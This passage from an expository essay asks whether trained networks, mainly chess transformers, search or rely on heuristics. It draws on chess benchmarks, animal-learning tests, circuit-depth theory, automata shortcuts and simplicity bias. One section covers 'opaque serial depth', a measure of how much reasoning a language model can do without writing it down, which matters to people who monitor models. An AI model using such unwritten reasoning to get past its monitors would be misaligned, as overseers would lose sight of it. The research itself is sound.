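| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
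| Freely shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% | 84.6% |
| Knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The legality column is strong evidence that the network doesn't rely on stored positions. The network chooses among nearly 2,000 possible moves, of which only a few dozen are legal on a typical board, so a legality rate of 90.2% on a board full of knights means it applies the movement rules piece by piece. On the puzzles of the removed types, its only illegal moves were with pinned pieces, which may not move because they shield their own king. It made that mistake in 4 of the 342 puzzles that had a pinned piece. However, heuristic and searching players both need to know the legal moves, so legality doesn't show which kind of player the network is.

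Agreement with Stockfish should be more informative, but the top-ten rates of 84.6% and 88.8% are only slightly better than chance. Only pawns and knights can move at the start of a game, and Mészáros and colleagues observe that neither Stockfish nor the network ever advances a pawn by a single square there, which leaves about 12 moves. A random pick from those 12 would be in Stockfish's top ten 83% of the time. The network matches Stockfish's first choice about 23% of the time, which is better than the 8% expected by chance.

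On the knights-and-rooks boards, the network's agreement with Stockfish was close to chance. A board with three rooks and nine knights has about 70 legal moves, so a random legal move would match Stockfish's first choice 1.4% of the time and be in its top ten 14% of the time. But White is so far ahead on these boards that many moves probably force mate. ChessBench gives all of those moves the same label and breaks ties arbitrarily, while Stockfish at test time prefers the fastest mate, so even a network that reproduced its training target perfectly would often choose a different move from Stockfish. The fall from 56.3% to 2.0% therefore exaggerates how badly the network played.

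The puzzles are the fairest comparison, because each position has only one good move (or, at the end, several that give mate). The network found the whole solution in 58.8% of ordinary puzzles and 54.7% of those with the removed types of position. A search whose rules and evaluation carried over to the new boards would lose little accuracy, but so would heuristics about attacks, defenses and pins, since a third queen attacks the same way as the first.

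### Whole games in Chess960 and Horde

Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play full games against Stockfish at its five weakest settings, which add noise to the engine's search. The network finished third of six in standard chess but fifth in Chess960, ahead of only the weakest setting. Against players on Lichess, however, its ratings were about the same in both games, at 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suspect that shuffled pieces hurt human players too, because people also rely on familiar patterns and memorized openings, whereas Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position.

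Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, judge the network of Ruoss and colleagues more harshly, describing its play in Chess960 as closer to amateur level and attributing this to memorized patterns. They trained simple classifiers to recognize six chess concepts, such as control of the center, from the network's internal activations. With their best method, the classifiers were 4 to 11 percentage points less accurate on Chess960 positions than on standard ones. This suggests that the network represents the two kinds of position somewhat differently, but a network that searched could do so too.

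Horde is a bigger change, because White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all the pawns. The network still made legal moves 96% of the time, but it came last in its tournament and won only 31 of 250 games as White. On Lichess it was rated above just 8.4% of Horde players.

A network that fails at an unfamiliar task may still be using search. Stockfish searches, but it can't play Horde, because it looks for checkmate and Black has no king to mate. Mészáros and colleagues had to use Fairy-Stockfish, a relative with built-in support for chess variants, as the opponent.

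The same problem can arise without any change in the goal. Suppose two moves lead to positions worth 0.9 and 0.4, on a scale from 0 (lost) to 1 (won). A searching network that has never trained on boards with nine knights might score them 0.5 and 0.6. It would generate both moves, follow each to its result, compare the scores correctly and play the worse move. Considering more moves could make its play worse, since the highest of many unreliable scores is often the one with the largest error. Poor play on unfamiliar boards is therefore evidence against search only if there is separate reason to think that the network still evaluates those boards accurately.

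### Changing what an outcome is worth

Experimental psychologists have a test that handles this difficulty better. They use it to find out whether an animal presses a lever out of habit or because it expects a particular reward. Both look identical while the reward keeps coming, so the experimenter changes the reward's value in a setting without the lever, then checks whether the animal's pressing changes.

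*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes the standard procedure. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Later, away from the lever, it eats the pellets and develops an aversion to them because it then receives an injection that makes it sick. A control group gets the same pellets and injections, but on separate days. Finally, the rats return to the lever, which now delivers nothing. If a rat presses less than the controls, it must be combining its knowledge that pressing brings pellets with its new aversion to them. A rat acting from habit keeps pressing even though it would refuse to eat the pellets.

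The final stage must withhold the pellets, because otherwise a habitual rat could learn during the test that pressing leads to something unpleasant, and press less for that reason. The test is whether the behavior changes at once. To control for a general loss of motivation, some experiments use two levers with different rewards and spoil only one of the rewards. Experimenters can also make a reward less valuable by giving the animal its fill of it just before the test. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) did this with flavored drinks, and mice with limited training pressed less for the flavor they had just had.

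Rats can perform the same task through goal-directed control or habit, depending on details of the training. They usually shift from goal-directed pressing to habit with practice, in some procedures after about 360 rewards. Bouton and colleagues found that rats were still goal-directed after more than 1,000 rewards when a 30-second tone signaled that pressing might earn a reward and only about half of the tones brought one. When every tone brought a reward, the pressing became habitual. An observer could not have distinguished the two groups by their trained behavior.

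The procedure lets the animal learn the new value and leaves the rest of the situation unchanged. The Horde games don't do this, and the chess network had no way to learn that the goal had changed. A fair equivalent would need a network that takes its goal as an input, or a way to retrain the network's evaluation separately from its choice of moves. Passing such a test would be evidence of look-ahead from an action to its outcome, but it would not meet the criterion for search, since a rat can stop pressing one lever without comparing alternatives.

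### Habits that imitate planning

Devaluation gives only a few data points per animal, so researchers wanted a task that would test for planning on every trial. Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed the one that became standard, the two-step task, in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011). A person first chooses between actions A and B. Action A leads to state *a* 70% of the time and to state *b* otherwise, and action B does the reverse. In each state the person makes another choice, which may earn a reward. The chances of reward drift slowly over the session.

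The revealing trials are those on which A happens to lead to *b* and the person wins there. Suppose that all values start at 0.5 and that each update moves a value halfway toward the result. A habit learner credits the action it took, so A rises to 0.75, B stays at 0.5, and it chooses A again. A planner credits state *b* and works out the actions from there:

$$Q(A) = 0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.75 = 0.575, \qquad Q(B) = 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.75 = 0.675$$

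It switches to B, the usual route to *b*. Daw and colleagues found both influences in human choices.

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated the task and found that planning did not increase reward. Their habit learner received a reward on 55.8% of trials and their planner on 55.7%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) also found this weakness in the design. Because animals might not bother to plan in such a task, Akam and colleagues studied a simplified version with more distinct reward probabilities, similar to those that animal researchers were starting to use. Each state offered a single action, and the usual transition happened 80% of the time. One state gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped between blocks of trials. In this version, the planner received a reward on 64.9% of trials and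 the habit learner on 59.4%.

In this version, the standard analysis, which measures how often an agent repeats its choice after each kind of trial, classed the simple habit learner as a planner. When the habit learner already strongly favored the right action, most of its trials had either a common transition with a reward or a rare transition without one. It then repeated its choice because it already favored that action, but the resulting pattern matched a planner's. Adding a term to the statistics for whether the choice was correct removes this error.

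Two other strategies survived the correction. One treats the last trial as a cue and learns by experience which action pays after each of the four possible cues. In effect it ends up with a small table:

| Last trial | Next choice |
|---|---|
| Reward in *a* | A |
| No reward in *a* | B |
| Reward in *b* | B |
| No reward in *b* | A |

The other strategy keeps a running estimate of which state is currently good and takes a fixed action for each estimate. Neither strategy works out where an action leads when it chooses. Both looked like planning in the analyses, and both earned more reward than the ordinary habit learner, so an animal with enough practice has a reason to develop them.

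The task separates planning from the simple habit its designers had in mind, but a better habit also passes it. Trained networks raise the same difficulty. Long training makes better habits more likely, and a chess network gets billions of training examples, far more practice than any rat.

*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021) uses a later version of the task that occasionally reverses the transitions, so that A starts leading mostly to *b*. A fixed response to "reward in *a*" then fails about as often as it succeeds, so neither of the strategies above works, while a planner can adjust its model. In principle, a larger habit could track both which transitions are in force and which state is good, with a fixed response to each of the four combinations. That takes more training and more memory than the four-entry table, so the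 new test makes imitation harder but doesn't rule it out.

### Algorithms that agree on every input

All of these tests need an input on which the candidates differ, but $2x+2$ and $2(x+1)$ agree on every input. Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters (2025), in *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, tried to tell such pairs apart by how fast a network learns something new. They trace the idea to the psychologist Edward Tolman, who observed in 1948 that animals learned routes through a maze faster if they had already wandered around it. He concluded that these animals had already learned a map.

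A program that computes $2 \cdot x + 2$ needs only a new multiplier to compute $4x+2$, but it also needs a new added constant to compute $4x+4$. A program that computes $2 \cdot (x+1)$ needs only a new multiplier to compute $4(x+1) = 4x+4$, but it also needs a new constant inside the parentheses to compute $4(x+0.5) = 4x+2$. So the first program should learn $4x+2$ faster, and the second should learn $4x+4$ faster.

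Morrison and colleagues trained 100 small networks, identical apart from their random starting weights, to compute $2x+2$ for inputs from −50 to 50. They then retrained each network on six such pairs of new mappings, with multipliers from 4 to 20. A network counted as faster on one mapping in a pair if its error was lower on that mapping in more than 60% of the early training batches. They assigned an algorithm to a network if at least five of the six pairs pointed to it. They assigned $2 \cdot x + 2$ to 13 networks and $2 \cdot (x+1)$ to 54, and left 33 unassigned.

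The networks' errors had no significant relation to the algorithm assigned to them, whether on the original inputs, on inputs from 50 to 150 or on inputs from 500 to 600. Statistical classifiers given those errors did no better than guessing $2 \cdot (x+1)$ every time. Looking for the intermediate values $2x$ and $x+1$ inside the networks did not distinguish the algorithms either, because on a task this simple both values can be read from every layer.

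The assignments are very unlikely to be noise. If each comparison were a coin flip, about 22 of the 100 networks would have received an assignment, and the chance of 67 or more would be below $10^{-13}$. But the six comparisons are very similar. Each compares a mapping that keeps the constant at 2 with one that scales it up with the multiplier, so a network with any consistent leaning would tend to give the same result in all six. The calculation shows that the networks have consistent leanings, but not that these come from their algorithms.

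Initial error does not explain why the networks learned one mapping faster than the other. The mapping $4x+2$ is slightly closer to $2x+2$ than $4x+4$ is, but the difference in initial squared error is only about 0.1%, and most of the assigned networks learned $4x+2$ more slowly. Morrison and colleagues also found consistent differences in two image classification experiments, which tested whether a network detects two shapes with the same label jointly or separately. A network with separate detectors should learn a new grouping faster. Based on relearning speed, they classified 29 of 60 networks as having joint detectors and 24 as having separate ones in one experiment, and 20 and 36 in the other.

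The most serious objection comes from a network that Morrison and colleagues built by hand. The network is simple enough to read directly. It multiplies its input by 2 and then adds 2. With ordinary gradient descent, it learned $4x+2$ faster than $4x+4$, as expected. They then added a penalty on the distance between the network's weights. Because the multiplier and the constant both started at 2, raising the multiplier toward 4 now pulled the constant up too, and the network learned $4x+4$ faster. The test therefore assigned two different algorithms to the same network when only the learning rule had changed.

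Morrison and colleagues leave two responses open. Inspecting a network's parts may be the better guide to its algorithm, in which case no one has yet confirmed that relearning speed identifies the right algorithm in the 100 trained networks. Or relearning speed may define a network's algorithm, in which case the algorithm depends on the learning rule. The second response is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of "algorithm", because the learning rule does nothing while the hand-built network turns 3 into 6 and then into 8. If "algorithm" has its ordinary meaning, relearning speed reflects both the algorithm and the learning rule, so a tester has to know how the rule changes the weights before inferring anything about the algorithm.

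## What limits on size and computing time rule out

A network's parameters limit how much it can store, and its number of layers limits how many operations it can perform in sequence during a forward pass. It can't implement an algorithm that exceeds either limit. This rules out some algorithms without any testing, though fewer than one might expect.

### How fast a full table grows

In the maze task, a table of every layout takes up only two megabytes, but the table grows quickly with the size of the grid. An $n \times n$ grid has $2^{n^2-2}$ layouts, since every cell but two can be open or blocked.

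| Grid | Layouts | Table at two bits per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | $2^{23}$, or 8.4 million | 2 megabytes |
| 6 × 6 | $2^{34}$, or 17 billion | 4.3 gigabytes |
| 7 × 7 | $2^{47}$, or 140 trillion | 35 terabytes |
| 8 × 8 | $2^{62}$, or $4.6 \times 10^{18}$ | 1.2 million terabytes |
| 10 × 10 | $2^{98}$, or $3.2 \times 10^{29}$ | $8 \times 10^{16}$ terabytes |

Breadth-first search uses the same code for all of these grids and needs only a little more memory to record the cells it has visited. Because that code determines all $2^{98}$ answers, it is a very short description of the table. A size limit therefore rules out a list with a separate entry for each layout, but not the function that the list represents.

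Chess has far too many positions for a network to store a full table. For *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, Tromp (2025) drew two million positions at random from a set of about $8.7 \times 10^{45}$ that contains every legal position, and with helpers worked out which of them a real game could reach. Between 5% and 6% were reachable, which puts the total at about $4.8 \times 10^{44}$, to within about 1%. The largest network of Ruoss and colleagues has 270 million parameters. At 32 bits each, they hold 8.6 billion bits, or one bit for every $5.6 \times 10^{34}$ legal positions.

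A more realistic alternative is that the network stores a table of its training data alone. ChessBench has 15.3 billion action-values, each in one of 128 ranges, which takes seven bits to record. All of them would take 107 billion bits, about 12 times what the network could hold, so it can't have stored every label separately. But a list of only the best moves would be much smaller. Picking one of about 30 legal moves takes roughly five bits, so 528 million boards would need 2.6 billion bits, plus whatever it takes to tell the boards apart. Size alone therefore doesn't rule out that the network has stored many of its training moves. Its accuracy on positions absent from training is stronger evidence against that.

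### Chess endgame tables

Programmers have built the full table for positions with few pieces by working backward from every checkmate. They mark the positions in which a player can give checkmate in one move, then the positions in which the opponent can't avoid moving into one of those, and so on until there are no new positions to mark. Any position left unmarked is a draw. Since 2018 such tables have covered every ending with up to seven pieces, including the kings.

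| Pieces on the board | Positions | Size of the Syzygy table |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 billion | 0.98 gigabytes |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | 160 gigabytes |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 18.4 terabytes |
| 8 | $3.8 \times 10^{16}$ | about 2,000 terabytes (estimate; unfinished) |

Chess endgame tables allow perfect play and contain some forced mates more than 500 moves long, which no engine could find by looking ahead during a game. A program that plays from a table still tries each legal move and looks up the result, so it searches one move deep. All the deeper computation happened when programmers built the table.

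Syzygy, the format in the last column, also compresses its entries. Its seven-piece table uses about a third of a bit per position, whereas recording each win, draw or loss separately would take about 1.6 bits if the three were equally common. This compression is possible because the results follow patterns. A network that learned such patterns would be somewhere between a table and a set of rules.

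Tables can also save space by covering only likely positions. In 2025 Lichess began using a partial eight-piece table of 69 terabytes. It contains about 1.3% of all eight-piece positions but, by the site's estimate, about half of those that occur in practical games.

At 32 bits per parameter, the 270-million-parameter network takes up 1.08 gigabytes, slightly more than the complete five-piece table. A network of this size can't contain a table for all of chess, but it could in principle contain one for the simplest endings and use something else for the rest. For most positions it needs a method that applies each stored item to many boards, and both heuristics and search procedures do this.

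### What fits in a fixed number of layers

Complexity theorists use circuits, which are loop-free networks of simple gates, to study limits on the number of successive steps. The number of gates measures the total work. The depth, which is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output, measures how long the work takes if every gate acts as soon as its inputs are ready.

TC⁰ is the class of problems that constant-depth threshold circuits can solve. These circuits use AND, OR and NOT gates, along with majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow polynomially with the input length, but the depth must stay the same.

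A transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within these limits. Each layer multiplies numbers, adds them, averages over the input tokens (the pieces the input is divided into) and applies a few simple functions. If the numbers have limited precision, a few levels of threshold gates can do each of these operations for any number of tokens, because majority gates can add a long list of numbers in constant depth. Thirty-two layers need 32 times as many levels as one layer, but the number of levels still doesn't grow with the input.

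Shallow circuits probably can't solve some search problems. Suppose the input is a game, written out as a graph of positions without cycles. The player to move wins if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and loses if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. The first condition is an OR and the second an AND, so finding the winner amounts to evaluating a circuit with one gate per position. No one knows how to evaluate arbitrary circuits without going through them more or less level by level. The problem is also P-complete, so if shallow circuits could solve it, they could solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

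Most complexity theorists believe that this is impossible, but no one has proved it. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) assume that they are right and call problems "inherently serial" if they have no shallow circuits of reasonable size. Under that assumption, they construct decision problems in which even choosing approximately optimal actions is inherently serial. A fixed-depth transformer can't solve all instances of such a problem in one forward pass, whether by search or by heuristics. The limit therefore applies to the function itself, whichever algorithm is used to compute it.

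### What a few more layers add

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, asked what transformers could do if the number of layers grew slowly with the input. One of their problems is graph connectivity, which asks whether a path leads from one given vertex of a graph to another. Under standard conjectures, no transformer of fixed depth can solve it for graphs of every size. If the depth grows with the logarithm of the number of vertices, however, a transformer can. Let $B_\ell(i,j)$ mean that a path of at most $2^\ell$ steps leads from $i$ to $j$. Then

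$$B_{\ell+1}(i,j) \iff \text{for some } k,\; B_\ell(i,k) \text{ and } B_\ell(k,j)$$

The transformer begins with single edges, and each round doubles the length of the paths it can detect. For a graph with $n$ vertices, it needs $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ rounds of two layers each. Setting up the problem and reading out the answer take another 18 layers, for a total of $18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ layers.

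By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 128 vertices and 80 layers for 2.1 billion. Merrill and Sabharwal call the larger graph size practically unbounded, which is true only of depth, because their construction also needs $n^2$ tokens for the graph and $n^3$ blank tokens as working space. That is about two million tokens for 128 vertices and about $10^{28}$ for 2.1 billion. Logarithmic depth is also probably still too shallow to evaluate arbitrary circuits.

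To test the role of depth, they trained transformers to track the combined effect of a long sequence of permutations of five objects, another task that probably lies outside TC⁰. The sequence length that the best networks could handle doubled with about every 4.8 extra layers. In six-layer networks, doubling the width increased that length by only about seven permutations.

In *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that depth mattered less consistently. They trained 54 transformers to write out searches for Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. On searches with frequent backtracking, doubling the width at a fixed depth changed the best accuracy by less than one percentage point. Deep networks beat wide ones by up to 11 points when they encoded each token's absolute position, but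 by less than one point when they encoded relative positions. Much of the apparent benefit of depth therefore came from how the networks represented position.

### Counting successive steps in a real model

The theorems describe how depth must grow but don't give the depth of a particular model. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to calculate it. The aim is to find out how much reasoning a language model can do without writing anything down, because people who monitor models can read only the reasoning that is written down.

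Their circuits have two kinds of gate. One combines two numbers by an operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the maximum, and the other applies a simple function to one number. If a network with $S$ parameters computes the function $f_\theta$, its depth is

$$\mathrm{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C}\; \max_{P \text{ in } C}\; \mathrm{Length}(P)$$

where $C$ ranges over circuits that compute $f_\theta$ with a number of gates polynomial in $S$, and $P$ ranges over the paths through $C$. Opaque serial depth is the largest such depth between two points that people can interpret, such as one written token and the next.

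The size restriction is meant to exclude lookup tables. Any function of $n$ inputs can be computed by a circuit that lists the answer to every input, with a depth of about $n$ and a number of gates exponential in $n$. If the definition allowed such circuits, a long computation could count as shallow because someone could have stored its results. But the restriction is hard to apply to a single model, because any fixed number of gates is below some polynomial. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that for practical decisions it may be better to consider only circuits that experts judge reasonable.

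They illustrate the calculation with a small network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output:

- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, which takes two steps.
- The second multiplies (one step), adds four numbers in pairs (two steps) and applies the function again (one step), which takes four steps.
- The output multiplies and adds four numbers, which takes three steps.

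The total is nine. For Gemma 3 27B, Google's 27-billion-parameter language model, the same method gives $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum of 131,072 tokens, this is 11,662. This figure is an upper bound because a shallower circuit may exist, and finding the shallowest one for a large network is intractable.

Such a bound can't distinguish two algorithms for the same function. The definition uses the shallowest permitted circuit, whatever the network itself does, so it assigns the same depth to a network that searches and one that applies rules if they have the same outputs and number of parameters.

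The limit on successive operations makes it very unlikely that a chess network copies Stockfish step by step. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each move in ChessBench, which is 150 million clock cycles on a 3 GHz processor. Gemma 3 27B can perform fewer than 12,000 successive operations per token, even though it has a hundred times as many parameters as Ruoss and colleagues' largest network.

However, many of Stockfish's steps don't depend on one another, and a network could do those at the same time. Suppose every position has 30 legal moves and a network looks four moves ahead, counting both players' moves. The search then reaches $30^4 = 810{,}000$ final positions. Finding the best of 30 scores takes five rounds of pairwise comparisons, so four levels take 20 steps, plus the steps needed to generate and score the positions. The network has more than enough layers for this, but width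 is a harder problem because it would have to represent 810,000 positions at once. A search inside a chess network would therefore have to consider only some of the legal moves, as well as look only a few moves ahead.

### Serial procedures with parallel equivalents

Even when each step of a procedure seems to need the result of the one before, a much shallower computation may give the same answer. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied this for finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states that read one symbol at a time. The state $q_t$ after symbol $\sigma_t$ is

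$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$$

where $\delta$ is the machine's transition rule. Following this rule directly takes $T$ steps for $T$ symbols.

The shortcut is to combine the symbols before applying them to a state. Suppose a lamp receives the commands "toggle", "turn on", "do nothing" and "toggle". The first two together have the same effect as "turn on", and the last two have the same effect as "toggle". Combining "turn on" with "toggle" gives "turn off", whatever state the lamp started in. This takes two rounds of combining instead of four steps, and 100 commands would take seven rounds. Liu, Ash and colleagues prove that a transformer with about $\log T$ layers, and a width that does not grow with $T$, can simulate any finite automaton on $T$ symbols in this way.

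Many automata have even shallower shortcuts. To reproduce a machine that tracks whether it has seen an odd or even number of 1s, a transformer can count all the 1s at once and then check whether the total is odd. For a large class of automata, called solvable, the depth need not grow with $T$. A transformer needs only two layers to track a walker in a corridor with a wall at each end, however long the corridor or the walk.

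To see whether training finds such shortcuts, Liu, Ash and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences. None of the networks had enough layers to take one step per symbol, so they must all have used some kind of shortcut. On the corridor task, the networks' attention patterns resembled the construction in the proof, with some heads picking out the times when the walker was at a wall.

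The shortcuts were less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. In the odd-or-even task, about 99.8% of random training sequences contain between 35 and 65 ones. The transformers became less accurate when the share of ones changed, with errors concentrated on counts that were rare in training. A network that counts the ones and has learned which familiar totals are odd would be expected to make such errors. A recurrent network, which updates its state one symbol at a time, remained perfectly accurate.

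A shallow network successfully trained to imitate a long serial procedure isn't following the procedure step by step, because it has too few layers to do so. It may have learned an exact parallel equivalent, or something that works only on familiar inputs.

### A parallel search that training found

Breadth-first search also has a parallel equivalent, in which a network doubles the length of the known paths instead of moving outward one step at a time. Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, found such a method in trained networks. Each network received a directed graph without cycles, a start vertex and a goal vertex, and had to name the next vertex on a path to the goal. They measured a problem's difficulty by its lookahead, roughly the number of steps a search must follow from the start to tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

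A network trained on simple random graphs did badly on longer lookaheads, because most of those graphs had a lookahead of only one or two. Saparov and colleagues therefore designed a "balanced" set of graphs, with lookaheads spread evenly up to 20 and the usual heuristics made useless. A six-layer transformer trained on 883 million of these examples, with up to 41 vertices each, was nearly perfect on all their test sets.

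They then reconstructed how the networks reached individual answers. For a given graph, they changed each attention weight in turn and recorded which changes affected the output. They also altered vertices in the input to find out what information each important attention step relied on. Finally, they traced the steps from the input to the answer and looked for an unbroken chain of one operation. Each vertex has a record of vertices reachable from it, and the operation adds to that record the record of one of those vertices. For example, if vertex 1's record includes 3, and vertex 3's record includes 5, then 5 is added to vertex 1's record. The network does this for all vertices at once, and each layer can double the length of the recorded paths.

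Saparov and colleagues call the method path merging. It accounted for almost all the examples they analyzed in the well-trained networks, but not for those in an untrained network. They acknowledge that the networks may also use other algorithms or heuristics on some inputs.

Path merging can count as search if the criterion is comparing what candidates lead to, because the network selects a next vertex from which the goal is reachable. But it visits vertices in a different order from breadth-first search and processes parts of the graph that a search from the start would never reach. A network that had learned path merging could therefore match the outputs of breadth-first search without following its steps.

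In a network trained on lookaheads of up to 12, the method worked for 13 and 14 but failed for anything longer. The network's merges were often smaller than they could have been, probably because training never required it to use its layers efficiently. Larger graphs also made the method harder to learn. With eight layers, the share of training runs that succeeded fell almost to zero as the graphs grew, and making the networks bigger didn't reliably reduce the training they needed. These networks were very small, though, and Saparov and colleagues don't rule out that much larger ones would do better.

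Networks trained on similar tasks have learned other methods. In *Spectral Journey* (2025), a transformer predicts shortest paths using distances between its learned representations of edges. The paper contrasts this with a six-layer network that finds paths through binary trees by repeating one operation from layer to layer. But success on trees is weaker evidence of search. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) points out that a tree has at most one path between two vertices, whereas a general directed graph can have cycles and dead ends, so an algorithm searching one has to keep track of where it has been.

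Too few layers can also push a network toward heuristics. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, analyzed a simplified transformer that, with $L$ layers, can connect vertices up to $3^L$ steps apart. If too many training examples have longer paths, the step-by-step method can't reduce the error on them, and training strengthens a rule that calls two vertices connected when both have many neighbors.

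Ye and colleagues saw the same effect in an ordinary two-layer transformer. After training on random graphs with 20 vertices, it was almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind but failed on nearly all graphs made of two separate chains of ten vertices. The longest path in such a chain has nine steps, which is the theoretical limit for two layers. When they removed training graphs with longer paths, the network learned to handle the chains. The architecture therefore had enough depth for the task, and the original failure was due to the training data.

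### Fixed boards and approximate answers

The theorems about TC⁰ concern inputs that grow without limit, but a chess board always has 64 squares. With a fixed board, a full table is a circuit of constant size, so ordinary chess is trivially in TC⁰. The table is far too large to build, but that follows from counting positions, not from the theorems. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play on boards of growing size takes exponential time, so extra depth alone wouldn't be enough on those boards.

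The theorems also concern exact answers on every input, including the hardest. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* acknowledges that a parallel method may solve most cases that come up in practice, or give good enough approximate answers. Imitation networks only have to meet this lower standard, and no theorem about depth rules out meeting it with either a shallow search or a large set of heuristics.

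Nor does a proof that suitable weights exist mean that training will find them, as the two-layer transformer's failure on the chains showed.

### Processing time as evidence

In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn proposed a stricter standard than matching outputs. If two systems carry out the same algorithm, their processing times should also rise and fall together from input to input, even if one runs on much faster hardware.

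In the maze task, running time would distinguish three programs that give the same answer on every layout. Breadth-first search takes longer when the goal is more steps away. A lookup table takes about the same time for every layout. The program that applies a rule first and searches only if the rule gets stuck would be fast on the training layouts and slow on many others.

Different algorithms can still have the same processing times. In 1966 the psychologist Saul Sternberg asked people whether a digit was on a short list they had just memorized. Each extra digit on the list added about 38 milliseconds to the response time, and Sternberg inferred that people check the items one at a time. In the early 1970s, James Townsend showed that checking the items in parallel can produce the same times.

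Suppose a serial process checks items one after another, and the time for each is random, with a constant rate of completion $v$. A parallel process works on all the items at once but divides a fixed capacity among those that remain. With $m$ items left, each finishes at rate $v/m$, so the next completion comes at the rate

$$m \times \frac{v}{m} = v$$

The parallel process has the same timing as the serial process at every stage, so their total times have the same average and distribution. A steady rise in response time therefore can't distinguish serial from parallel processes, though more elaborate experiments can in some cases.

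A feed-forward network takes the same time on every input whether its layers compare lines of play or apply rules, so its timing doesn't provide even ambiguous evidence of which it does. Timing is informative when a system can use more computation on harder inputs, as language models do when they write out intermediate steps and as some Sokoban networks do when researchers give them extra steps before a move. For a single forward pass, the closest substitute for timing is the layer at which the answer first appears, which can only be found by looking inside the network.

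## Which algorithm training favors

Many candidate algorithms fit within the limits on size and depth, and a loss on outputs is the same for all candidates that give the same answers. A training run still ends with one set of weights, determined by the architecture, the random starting weights, the optimizer (the rule that converts the loss into changes to the weights) and the data.

### A bias toward simple functions

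Part of this inductive bias exists before any training. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis studied a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each, and one binary output. The inputs have $2^7 = 128$ combinations, so each function is a list of 128 zeros and ones, and there are $2^{128}$ (about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$) such lists. They drew the weights at random, up to ten billion times, and counted how often each function appeared.

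If every function were equally likely, they would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice. Instead, some functions came up over and over. A curve that fits the counts suggests that the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. The common functions were all simple, in the sense that their lists of outputs compress well. This agrees with an upper bound from information theory on the probability $P(f)$ that random weights yield the function $f$:

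$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f) + b}$$

Here $\tilde{K}(f)$ estimates the length in bits of the shortest description of $f$, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on $f$. With $a = 1$, ten extra bits of description reduce the upper bound by a factor of about a thousand. An upper bound does not guarantee that simple functions come up often, and *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) reports unusual settings in which the bias toward them disappears.

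The spread of the starting weights can change the strength of the bias. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues trained ten-layer networks from 1,000 random initializations on 64 of the 128 inputs. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit those 64 inputs perfectly. Networks that started from a narrow spread of weights typically found a function simpler than the target, while those with a spread eight times as wide typically found a more complex one. When the target was simple, the wide-spread networks also made many more errors on the other 64 inputs. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so a weak preference for simple functions doesn't outweigh the number of complex ones.

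These probabilities also matter for trained networks. According to the 2023 preprint of the same paper, gradient descent arrives at each function about as often as random sampling would if one kept only the weights that fit the training data. To a first approximation, most of the bias in these experiments comes from the architecture and the starting weights rather than the optimizer.

The result ranks functions, though, and several algorithms can compute the same function. If $P(f, A)$ is the probability that random weights compute $f$ by algorithm $A$, then

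$$P(f) = \sum_A P(f, A)$$

and the experiments measure only the total. Suppose random weights give the correct first move on every layout of the grid task with a probability of $10^{-30}$. Nearly all of that probability could belong to networks that search, or nearly all of it to networks that use rules. The description length doesn't help, because $\tilde{K}(f)$ describes the outputs and is therefore the same for breadth-first search and for the table of all its answers.

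A simplicity bias can favor one program over another when the two agree on the training data but differ elsewhere. For example, it would favor the one-cell rule over breadth-first search because the rule has a much shorter description.

### Free energy

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks, compares regions of weight space instead of functions. Suppose someone starts with a prior distribution $\varphi(w)$ over the weights $w$ and updates it by Bayes' rule on $n$ training examples. Let $L_n(w)$ be the average loss, measured as negative log-likelihood. The posterior probability that the weights lie in a small region $W$ around a solution $w^*$ is proportional to $e^{-F_n(W)}$, where $F_n$ is the free energy:

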